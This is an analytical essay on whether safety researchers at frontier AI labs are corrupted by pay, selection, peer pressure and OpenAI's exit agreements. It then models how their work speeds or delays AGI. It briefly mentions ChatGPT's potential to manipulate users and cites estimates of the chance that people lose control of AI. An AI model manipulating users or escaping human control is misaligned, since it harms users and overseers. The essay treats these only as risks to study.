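Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argued in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025) that one safety-minded person cannot influence a 1,000-person company that has investors to satisfy and rivals to beat. "The influence goes entirely the other way," she wrote. In 2016 she had favored putting safety people into OpenAI, because a few employees could still affect the culture of a small company. She thinks this was no longer possible by the time ChatGPT came out, and that OpenAI later proved its safety teams were expendable.

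Elmore worries more about people staying silent than about wasted effort. Some people say little about AI's dangers because they have signed confidentiality agreements. Others hope to work at a lab, want to cooperate with people who do, or defer to friends who think well of Anthropic. These pressures also affect people who have never worked at a frontier company. A commenter asked what would happen if every safety-minded employee quit and less careful people replaced them. Elmore expected almost nothing to change at the companies, but thought the safety movement outside them would become clearer and more effective.

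She admitted that she had left out much of her evidence. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that the people he knew of at the labs did not give him the impression that corruption was inevitable, and asked her how it showed. He thought people who wanted jobs in AI policy were under more pressure to stay quiet. He also pointed out that people at a frontier company can have a better platform for warnings, because they know more and the public can see that they do.

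Jason, another commenter on Elmore's post, took no side but thought two claims worth considering: that people underestimate how much money, power and prestige affect their judgment, and that they overestimate their influence on others while underestimating others' influence on them. He suspected that nearly everyone believes they influence other people more than other people influence them. That cannot be true of everyone, because the total influence people exert on each other equals the total they receive.

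When colleagues influence one another, a small group's views tend to shift more than a large group's. If 5 percent of a company's employees work on safety, and each employee has the same slight influence on every other, the safety researchers' views move 19 times as far as everyone else's, because 95 percent of the staff are outside their group. The imbalance is smaller in real companies because safety researchers spend much of their time with one another, some of their colleagues on other teams share their concerns, and one persuasive team leader may have more influence than a hundred other people.

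### Who joins and who stays

Selection can change the prevailing view in a workforce without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers and half of them think it is reckless. If 40 of those 50 quit, along with 10 of the others, only 10 of the remaining 50 think so, or 20 percent. An outsider might wrongly conclude that the company had won its critics over.

Something like this probably happened at OpenAI. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo as saying that nearly half of the staff who had focused on the long-term risks of AI had left within several months. Kokotajlo had himself quit in protest, and the share depends on who is counted, but others also reported many departures that year, which fits his account. Those who left because they distrusted the company had clearly kept some independence. Their exits also made the remaining staff a poor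 guide to what safety researchers in general thought of OpenAI.

Companies do not seem to hire only people who think AI is safe, though doing so would have a similar effect. Qureshi describes off-the-record interviews with researchers at frontier labs, who acknowledged the risks and were building AI anyway. Some were optimistic about humanity's future, and some thought the technology was coming regardless. Others feared ending up in a "permanent underclass" or hoped to build a worthy successor to humanity. A company has little need to change the minds of people who join with reasons like these for working on AI despite the danger.

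Samuel Marks has remarked that concern at Anthropic rises with seniority. This suggests that worried people don't tend to leave, because if they did, the staff who stayed long enough to become senior should be the least worried. But the remark is one team leader's impression, and senior people may feel freer to admit their fears.

### Salaries and shares

Frontier companies pay enough to affect people's plans. Brookings puts the pay packages of standout AI researchers at $5 million or more a year. Many OpenAI employees have earned more in shares than in salary, and for years they could sell the shares only when the company arranged a sale. These employees had a financial stake in OpenAI's success and a reason not to upset the people who ran the sales.

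If money strongly affected judgment, employees with large holdings would rate their company's safety more highly than equally well-informed colleagues with small ones, and people would become more critical after selling. A few public cases cannot establish either pattern, because the people involved chose to speak, but they do show that the effect has limits.

Andrew Ho, a researcher who did not work on safety, left OpenAI in July 2026 with about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until some time after the company's stock market listing. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘I’m just stuck’* that Ho publicly called the frontier labs overvalued and urged former colleagues to sell if they could. Ho thought it plausible that OpenAI's value would fall by half after the listing. He was speaking against his own interest, since the shares were a huge part of his wealth. But he also had a new interest,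 because he was starting a company to sell labs training data for the kinds of work he said their models still did badly.

Ho suspected that the attitude of most of his former colleagues was "Don't think too hard about these questions," and added that this might be for the best. If he is right, money may affect employees' judgement more by giving them a reason to avoid drawing conclusions than by changing the ones they draw.

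Kokotajlo risked much more by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity at stake at about $2 million, and he estimated that it was at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. He and Jacob Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic equity, show that some people will risk or give up equity to speak freely, but news stories would not include an employee who considered the same choice and kept quiet. Elmore thinks even outsiders who buy shares in frontier companies take a similar risk, because they tie their own success to the companies' success.

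### Pressure from colleagues

Motivated reasoning means letting the conclusion you want affect how you judge the evidence. A researcher who likes their job and colleagues wants to believe the work does good. When the company relaxes a safety rule, being convinced by its reasons is more comfortable than thinking about resigning. The warning sign is a researcher who changes their mind repeatedly over several years, always in the direction that lets them stay.

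Researchers also change their minds because they learn things. Someone who finds that a company's security is better than they had feared should worry less about theft. But learning should sometimes make people more worried, and it should make their predictions more accurate. A new recruit could write down how likely various accidents seem, update the list every year, and compare the forecasts with what happened. If the forecasts became more reassuring than events justified, the job probably biased the recruit.

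Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter is a firsthand account of pressure at Anthropic. He had worked there since 2023, including on defenses against the use of AI for bioterrorism, and had led the Safeguards Research Team since it formed in early 2025. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* quotes him as writing in February 2026 that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Sharma did not say who applied this pressure or which decisions it affected.

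Reporters differed on whom Sharma's remark described. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) applied it to the safety team and connected it with bioterrorism, while Landymore took it to be about employees in general. Sharma, who hoped to study poetry next, also wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises". Gizmodo notes that he did not name the crises, although a footnote mentioned a "poly-crisis" and cited a book on a philosophy called CosmoErotic Humanism.

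Sharma's letter would fit either a company that often gives in to commercial pressure or one whose staff find the trade-offs painful but usually make the right choice. *Entrepreneur* reports that Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week with more specific objections. She objected to the company's advertising strategy and to ChatGPT's potential for manipulating users, so readers could compare her fears with what OpenAI did next. Shaya Zarkesh's account of how Anthropic's staff talk themselves into giving up safety principles is also more useful than Sharma's, because he names some of the principles.

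### Confidentiality and OpenAI's exit agreements

Confidentiality obligations can keep researchers from sharing their judgment without changing it. If these obligations hide a lot of criticism, we would expect former employees to say little when they leave and more once the company releases them from the obligations.

In May 2024 Vox revealed why so few former OpenAI employees had criticized the company. New employees signed papers saying that if they ever left, they would have to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their vested shares, the ones they had already earned. Few of them gave this much thought, because a general release normally just gives up legal claims against an employer. The release that OpenAI (2024) handed to departing staff went much further:

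- The employee agreed not to make disparaging statements to anyone in a way likely to harm OpenAI's reputation. The clause had no end date.
- The employee had to keep the terms secret forever, except from a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family, and was liable if any of them told someone else.
- If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the shares and recover its legal fees.
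- The employee could still complain to a government agency, but gave up any money the agency might win on their behalf.

The release made exceptions for valid court orders and for rights that an employee cannot legally sign away, such as the right under US labor law to act together with colleagues. Most people would have needed a lawyer to work out which criticisms these exceptions covered, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. Vox reporter Kelsey Piper wrote, in a passage reprinted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, that even admitting the agreement existed would break it.

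A California employment lawyer called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider. Sam Altman said he had not known about it. Vox then published incorporation papers for the company that held employees' equity. Altman had signed them in April 2023, and they gave the company sweeping powers over the shares. He may not have read or remembered those passages, but his signature makes his ignorance harder to excuse.

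On May 23, OpenAI backed down and told former employees that it had never canceled anyone's vested shares and never would, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). NBC Los Angeles reported that OpenAI also promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and to release people who had already signed, except where the clause bound both sides. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologized for the distress. The threat may have kept people quiet even though OpenAI never carried it out.

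Twelve days later, current and former employees published the "Right to Warn" letter. The timing suggests the agreements had been holding back criticism, but the Superalignment team's collapse had also just given people more to criticize. In July whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to act against agreements that discourage staff from going to regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI about the same problem.

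Former staff still have to keep the company's secrets. Kokotajlo never signed OpenAI's exit agreement and could criticize the company freely, but the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still applied. Managers can also discourage current staff from publishing. Landymore reports that before Tom Cunningham quit his job as an economics researcher at OpenAI, he accused the company of turning his team into a propaganda arm and discouraging research critical of AI's effects.

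Anthropic had also put non-disparagement terms into some severance agreements, and some people who signed could not reveal that they had. One of its co-founders said the company had never tied these terms to vested equity and had begun removing them in June 2024. Neel Nanda, who had signed such an agreement before he moved to Google DeepMind, asked Anthropic to release him, and it did. He wrote in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he had undervalued his ability to speak freely. Once free to criticize Anthropic, he had nothing "too disparaging" to say beyond his dislike of secret agreements, though others who signed might have had more to say.

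### Employees who still criticize

Elmore's claim that influence runs entirely from company to employee is too strong. Evan Hubinger at Anthropic and Tomek Korbak at OpenAI spoke critically in public while they worked there, and staff complaints helped stop Greg Brockman's second donation. Most employees could still drift toward the company's view, because these critics may be unusual.

Employees' opinions also rest on information that outsiders lack, such as how an unreleased model behaves or how often a safeguard fails. That is a reason to take both their alarm and their reassurance seriously. When employees disagree, outsiders have trouble judging who is right because they usually cannot see the evidence behind either view.

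Elmore publicly accused Joe Carlsmith of selling out by moving to Anthropic in November 2025, as she recalls in *Read “The moral critic of the AI industry”*. Carlsmith's essay about his decision was unflattering to his new employer, but he wrote it as he was joining, before the job could have changed him much. His writing after several years there will be better evidence of how the job affects his judgement.

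Even then, he and Elmore could disagree about what it showed. Suppose a researcher has worked for five years at a company building AI and still says that AI may kill everyone. Elmore would probably say that the company had bought the researcher's labor without changing the researcher's opinions. The researcher might answer that the work makes a catastrophe less likely. Their disagreement is about whether the work helps, which the researcher's independence of mind cannot settle.

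### What researchers can do to protect their judgment

Jason suggested four precautions for people who take these jobs anyway:

- Make a plan for checking, as objectively as possible, whether the company is changing your views.
- Live well below your salary and save most of the rest, so that you can afford to leave.
- Keep enough friends outside the company that quitting would not cost you your social life.
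- Announce "yellow lines" that would make you seriously consider leaving and "red lines" that would make you go.

The precautions all address money or social pressure and do little about selection or confidentiality. Jason offered no evidence that they work and was open to the possibility that nothing does.

The blogger lovkush goes further and argues that frontier lab employees who worry about catastrophe, or who signed "Pacing the Frontier", have a duty to publish their red lines regularly and say whether they would leave. A public promise is harder to forget than the private note that Benjamin Todd recommends sharing with friends. It may also be vaguer, because employees cannot publish a red line that mentions a confidential project, and their employer may not welcome a precise one.

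"I will leave if the company drops its promise to pause" is a firmer commitment than "I will leave if the company becomes reckless", which lets the researcher decide what counts as reckless later, when their judgement may already have shifted. Anyone at Anthropic who had written the first sentence in 2024 would have had to act on it or explain it away in February 2026. A proper test of whether judgement shifts would be to collect such statements from a group of recruits, keep them sealed for three years, and then count how many of the conditions had been met and how many of the recruits had left.

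*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge under which researchers would promise to stop capabilities work temporarily once enough others had promised the same. The list of names would also show how many people were willing to make a sacrifice. The pledge is meant to support researchers' independence, but it also depends on that independence, because researchers who had come to share the company's view would not sign.

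William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that a company's major decisions involve at least some people without a conflict of interest, so that those with vast wealth or power at stake do not decide alone. Outside evaluators could fill this role if they had enough access and did not depend on the company for income.

Given these exit agreements, researchers may also want to ask for a company's exit terms before accepting its job offer. Nanda regretted that he had not seriously considered refusing to sign and walking away. Someone who has savings and has read the terms in advance can refuse more easily.

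## Estimating the net effect on the pace of development

Safety-minded people at frontier companies bring AGI closer when they add to capabilities research and push it back when they cause a delay. A simple model can express both effects in days. Its numbers are illustrative, and several are little more than guesses, but the model helps show which disagreements matter.

### A model of acceleration and delay

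One formula estimates how much sooner AGI arrives because a group of people works at the companies:

Acceleration = *T* × *e* × *s* × (1 − *r*)

- *T* is the number of days until AGI would arrive without the group.
- *e* is the responsiveness of progress to research input. If *e* is 0.5, 1 percent more input makes progress 0.5 percent faster.
- *s* is the percentage the group adds to research input, including any capability spillover from its safety work.
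- *r* is the fraction of that input that other people would have supplied anyway.

Suppose AGI is five years away, or 1,825 days, and the group adds 1 percent to research input. If *e* is 0.5, progress is 0.5 percent faster, which saves about 9 days. If other people would have done 80 percent of the group's work, the group is responsible for about 1.8 of those days.

A second formula estimates how much later AGI arrives because the group makes a company pause:

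Delay = *p* × *L* × *k*

Here *p* is the chance that the group's presence causes a pause, *L* is the length of the pause in days, and *k* is the pass-through, the share of one company's delay that becomes a delay for the whole field. With a 5 percent chance of a 42-day pause (the length of the pretraining delay Anthropic announced in November 2026) and a pass-through of 0.2, the expected delay for the field is about 0.4 days. This averages a 95 percent chance of no delay and a 5 percent chance of a delay of about 8 days.

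With these numbers, AGI arrives about 1.4 days earlier than it would have without the group. If the pass-through is 1, the expected delay rises to 2.1 days and AGI arrives about 0.3 days later. But if nobody would have replaced the group, the acceleration is 9 days, and AGI still arrives about 7 days earlier even with a pass-through of 1.

One person has a much smaller effect. If 3,000 people are advancing the frontier, roughly the top of Zvi Mowshowitz's range, one more engineer brings AGI about an hour and a half closer over the five years, or about seven hours if the engineer is irreplaceable.

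### Which assumptions change the answer

The table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others unchanged, for acceleration and delay to cancel out.

| Input | Starting value | Value at which the effects cancel | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to AGI (*T*) | 1,825 days | 420 days | Forecasts, which differ widely |
| Responsiveness (*e*) | 0.5 | 0.12 | Published estimates, from near 0 to 0.8 |
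| Added input (*s*) | 1% | 0.23% | Rough staff counts |
| Replaceability (*r*) | 80% | 95% | Only how hard the posts are to fill |
| Chance of causing a pause (*p*) | 5% | 22% | A few cases, mostly with disputed causes |
| Length of pause (*L*) | 42 days | 183 days | Several announced pauses, mostly of weeks |
| Pass-through (*k*) | 0.2 | 0.87 | No measurements, only rough gaps between companies |

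The net effect depends on how far away AGI is, because extra researchers save less time if it is close, while a six-week pause delays it by six weeks either way. In this model, the acceleration is therefore less of a concern for someone who expects AGI in a year than for someone who expects it in 20 years.

The inputs also depend on one another, because the people with the most influence over executives are usually the hardest to replace. Combining the replaceability of junior safety researchers with the influence of leading capabilities researchers would make the inside strategy look better than it is.

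### How much difference extra researchers make

Economists express responsiveness as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Nobody has measured it directly at a frontier company, but economists have inferred it from budgets. If a company gets more research from its last dollar of chips than from its last dollar of salaries, it should move money from salaries to chips until the last dollar spent on each yields the same amount. Under standard assumptions, an input's share of the budget then equals the elasticity of research output with respect to that input.

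Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) used this method in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* and got a high estimate of 0.8 for the elasticity of AI research output to labor, leaving 0.2 for computing, because payroll made up about 80 percent of the value added by American research and development organizations. The low figure for computing helps explain why the number of AI papers and patents doubled only about every ten years while computing resources doubled about every two. But the payroll share comes from 2017 data on research organizations in general, and a frontier company spends far more of its budget on chips.

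Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that researcher pay was about a third of the cost of training frontier models. An elasticity of one third would reduce the acceleration in the worked example from 1.8 days to 1.2 days. The elasticity may be lower still, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls this "stepping on toes" and gives it as one reason why doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress.

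The largest uncertainty is whether more people can make up for a shortage of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports opposite results from two models. In the baseline model, labor and computing power were strong substitutes, so a company could replace one with the other fairly easily. In the alternative model, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, they were strong complements. If the alternative model is right and chips are the scarcer input, a new researcher mostly waits for computing time, and *e* is close to zero.

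AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* also expected computing power for experiments to limit progress, even if research labor became abundant. They thought that designing experiments and choosing projects better could still produce many more insights from the same chips. A careful researcher who stops colleagues from wasting computing power on a large experiment might therefore speed up progress more than the average recruit.

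*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) modeled progress in time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete. Halving the growth of computing power would cut the growth in time horizon by about 45 percent if staff numbers kept growing as before, or by 50 percent if staff growth halved too. Staff growth accounts for only about a tenth of progress in that model.

These estimates all draw on a period when companies were adding staff and chips at the same time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that some of the progress researchers seem to have made through better software may have come from more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could find out by randomly giving some teams more people and others more chips. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice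 the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Why the acceleration may level off

The acceleration formula assumes that extra researchers keep saving time at the same rate until AGI arrives, so a group saves twice as many days over ten years as over five. This assumption is wrong if ideas get harder to find, because the group's early discoveries leave harder problems for later.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort at AI companies has been tripling every year. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard, has also roughly tripled every year. In the standard model of innovation they start from, efficiency eventually depends on the current amount of research effort, so a group that permanently adds 1 percent to that effort eventually puts the field only about three days ahead of where it would otherwise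 be.

On this calculation, the group brings AGI at most about three days closer before allowing for replaceability, compared with nine days in the simple formula. The effect is barely larger if AGI is further away. If others would have done 80 percent of the work, the acceleration falls to about 0.7 days, and a pass-through of about 0.3 would cancel it. These estimates hold only while research effort keeps growing at the assumed rate, and they ignore the possibility that AI will do more of the research.

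### How much of one company's delay reaches the field

Pass-through depends mainly on how far ahead the pausing company is. If the leader pauses for 42 days and its rivals carry on, the field loses 42 days or the length of the leader's lead, whichever is shorter. A pass-through of 0.2 therefore corresponds to a lead of about 8 days. With a lead of 30 days it would be about 0.7, and with a lead of 42 days or more it would be 1.

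Amodei's remark that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart is consistent with any of these figures. The pass-through could be lower than the lead suggests if the pause strengthens a rival, or higher if rivals depend on copying the leader's models and methods. If other companies stop in response, the field might be delayed by more than the first company's lead, or even by more than the length of its pause.

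The pausing company can also make up some of the time itself. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives the example of a lab whose computing power quadruples every year and that normally spends half of it on capabilities research. If the lab starts this research a year late, it needs only an eighth of its computing power to progress as fast as it would have a year earlier. If it still uses half, it progresses faster than that and recovers part of the lost year.

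### Dividing computing power between customers, capabilities and safety

Safety staff can also slow capabilities research without a pause, by getting computing power that would otherwise have gone to that research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this tradeoff. In its reference case, a company uses 45 percent of its computing power to serve customers, 50 percent for capabilities research and 5 percent for safety research.

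Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumed this split, which can be partly checked against Anthropic's public figures. The company estimated, based on rough labels, that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026. Paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its spending on computing in the first half of that year, much less than Gan's 45 percent for all customers. The rest of the spending included free users and Anthropic's own use of its models, so the share for capabilities research is unclear.

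The model covers the period from an AI system that can automate coding to one that outperforms top experts. With the reference split, this period lasts 18 months and there is a 75 percent chance that people lose control of AI. Gan took both figures from an example by the AI Futures Project. He also assumed that computing power doubles every six months and that the pace of capabilities research rises with the square root of the computing power it gets. This elasticity of one half is the same as in the worked example above, but it applies to chips rather than people and is not estimated from data.

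In this model, more safety research slows the frontier only if it takes computing power from capabilities research. Each percentage point of computing power moved from capabilities to safety delays the end of the period by about 0.11 months, or a little over three days. Halving the computing power for capabilities research delays it by 4.1 months, compared with 7.5 months if the company's computing power were not growing. If the extra computing power comes from serving customers instead, they get less service, but every new capability arrives on its original date.

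Where the company should get computing power for safety research depends on how many of its chips customers could use once capabilities research no longer needed them. If customers could use nearly all of them, they would benefit greatly from the company finishing sooner, so Gan's calculation favors taking the computing power for safety from customers now. If customers could use no more than they already have, they would lose less from a delay, and the company should take some computing power from capabilities research too. In his baseline, the answer changes when customers could use about 63.5 percent of the total.

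Capabilities research should also contribute, regardless of what customers could use later, if it takes more than about 64 percent of the company's computing power or if its pace depends only weakly on computing power. Gan thinks Anthropic fits this case because its accounts show that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. But he concedes that capabilities research could take less than 64 percent of Anthropic's computing power.

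In the baseline, the company could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent without any delay by moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early in the period. Customers would lose 11.5 percent of the value they would otherwise have received over the 18 months. Even in the case where slowing capabilities research made the most sense, allowing a slowdown lowered the risk by less than one further percentage point, with a delay of about two weeks.

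These percentages depend on strong assumptions about safety research, including that half of what the company normally learns about safety requires no dedicated computing power. The model also has only one company, which is under an enforced rule, and it represents rivals by a 12-month limit on delay. In the baseline, safety work does not advance capabilities. Gan tried versions in which it does, and found that not knowing about this spillover in advance led to much worse results than not knowing how productive safety research would be.

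Under Gan's equations, a company that stopped capabilities research for 42 days at the start of the period, while new chips kept arriving, would make up most of the lost time and finish about 15 days late. Using 15 days for *L* in the simple model reduces the expected delay from 0.4 to 0.15 days.

### What the simple model leaves out

**Founding a rival company.** Anthropic's founders did much more than add a small percentage to research input, because their company raised its own money, bought its own chips and gave OpenAI another competitor. One critic guesses that Anthropic brought advanced AI three to five months closer, which is far more than any figure in the worked example. The founders also gained the power to order a pause, which makes *p* much higher for them than for ordinary staff.

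Averages obscure rare discoveries that have large effects. If a group has a 1 percent chance of finding an idea that brings AGI six months closer, that chance alone adds about 1.8 days of expected acceleration, as much as all the group's ordinary work in the example.

Paul Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release brought AGI one to four weeks closer, mostly through its effect on investment, which the formula does not include. Better models bring in revenue or attract investors, and companies spend the money on chips and data to build still better models. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop, but they found little evidence of how much extra funding a given improvement brings in. Investors have funded most of the companies' spending, and their expectations can change faster than revenue.

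Safety-minded staff may make a later joint slowdown by AI companies more likely by building trust between rivals, designing ways to check compliance, or persuading their executives. If a group raises the chance of a one-year slowdown across the whole field by 1 percentage point, the expected delay is 3.7 days, twice the acceleration in the example. A group that makes rivals distrust each other could have the opposite effect.

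As AI systems take over research, adding 1 percent more people adds less than 1 percent to the total effort. But if a human researcher makes the AI systems better at research, the improvement can carry over to their successors. The resulting acceleration might then keep growing instead of leveling off.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether this process already sustains itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measured model capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. By their calculation, acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. They stress that both numbers are very uncertain and note that the gain has been rising.

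A pause of a given length would also delay more progress if AI sped up research. The researchers Forethought interviewed thought abundant AI research labor might make AI progress 2 to 20 times faster. At 10 times today's pace, a 42-day pause would delay as much progress as a 420-day pause would today. An insider who could cause only one pause might therefore do more good by waiting, but could lose influence or leave in the meantime.

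### Why a later AGI is not automatically a safer one

A delay reduces risk only if something useful happens during it. Gan distinguishes danger that builds up for as long as a dangerous model is in use from danger that comes with each increase in capability, however slowly it happens. Slower progress prolongs exposure to the first kind and does not directly reduce the second. It helps by giving safety researchers more time to learn before each more dangerous model arrives.

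Whether that benefit is large enough depends on how productive safety research is. Gan compared taking computing power for safety research from capabilities research with taking it from customers. In his baseline, taking it from capabilities research cuts 25 percent more of the danger, because slower progress gives safety researchers more time. But if safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as he assumed, slower progress does more harm by prolonging exposure to the danger than good by allowing more time to learn. If safety research teaches nothing, moving computing power to it from capabilities research makes catastrophe more likely.

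A complete pause differs from slower research because it can create a hardware overhang that speeds up progress afterward. Faster progress leaves less time to study each new AI model. In Gan's model, it also means the company spends less time at each dangerous level of capability, so an early pause can lower risk even if nobody learns anything. Which effect is larger depends on whether the main danger comes from using an AI model that people have not studied enough or from using one for too long.

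It also matters which company leads when AGI arrives. If a careful company pauses and a reckless one overtakes it, AGI may come two weeks later and still be more dangerous. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argued that safety researchers should aim to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, and warned that naive attempts to make AI safer could backfire. By that standard, a group that brings AGI two days closer could still do good if its methods make the resulting system much safer.

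Gan's scenario can be used to estimate how large that improvement would have to be. He interpreted one of the AI Futures Project's judgments to mean that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 40 percent, an average of about 0.1 percentage points per day of delay. At that rate, the 1.4 days of acceleration in the worked example would raise the risk by about 0.13 percentage points, so the group's safety work would have to lower it by more than that to do good overall.
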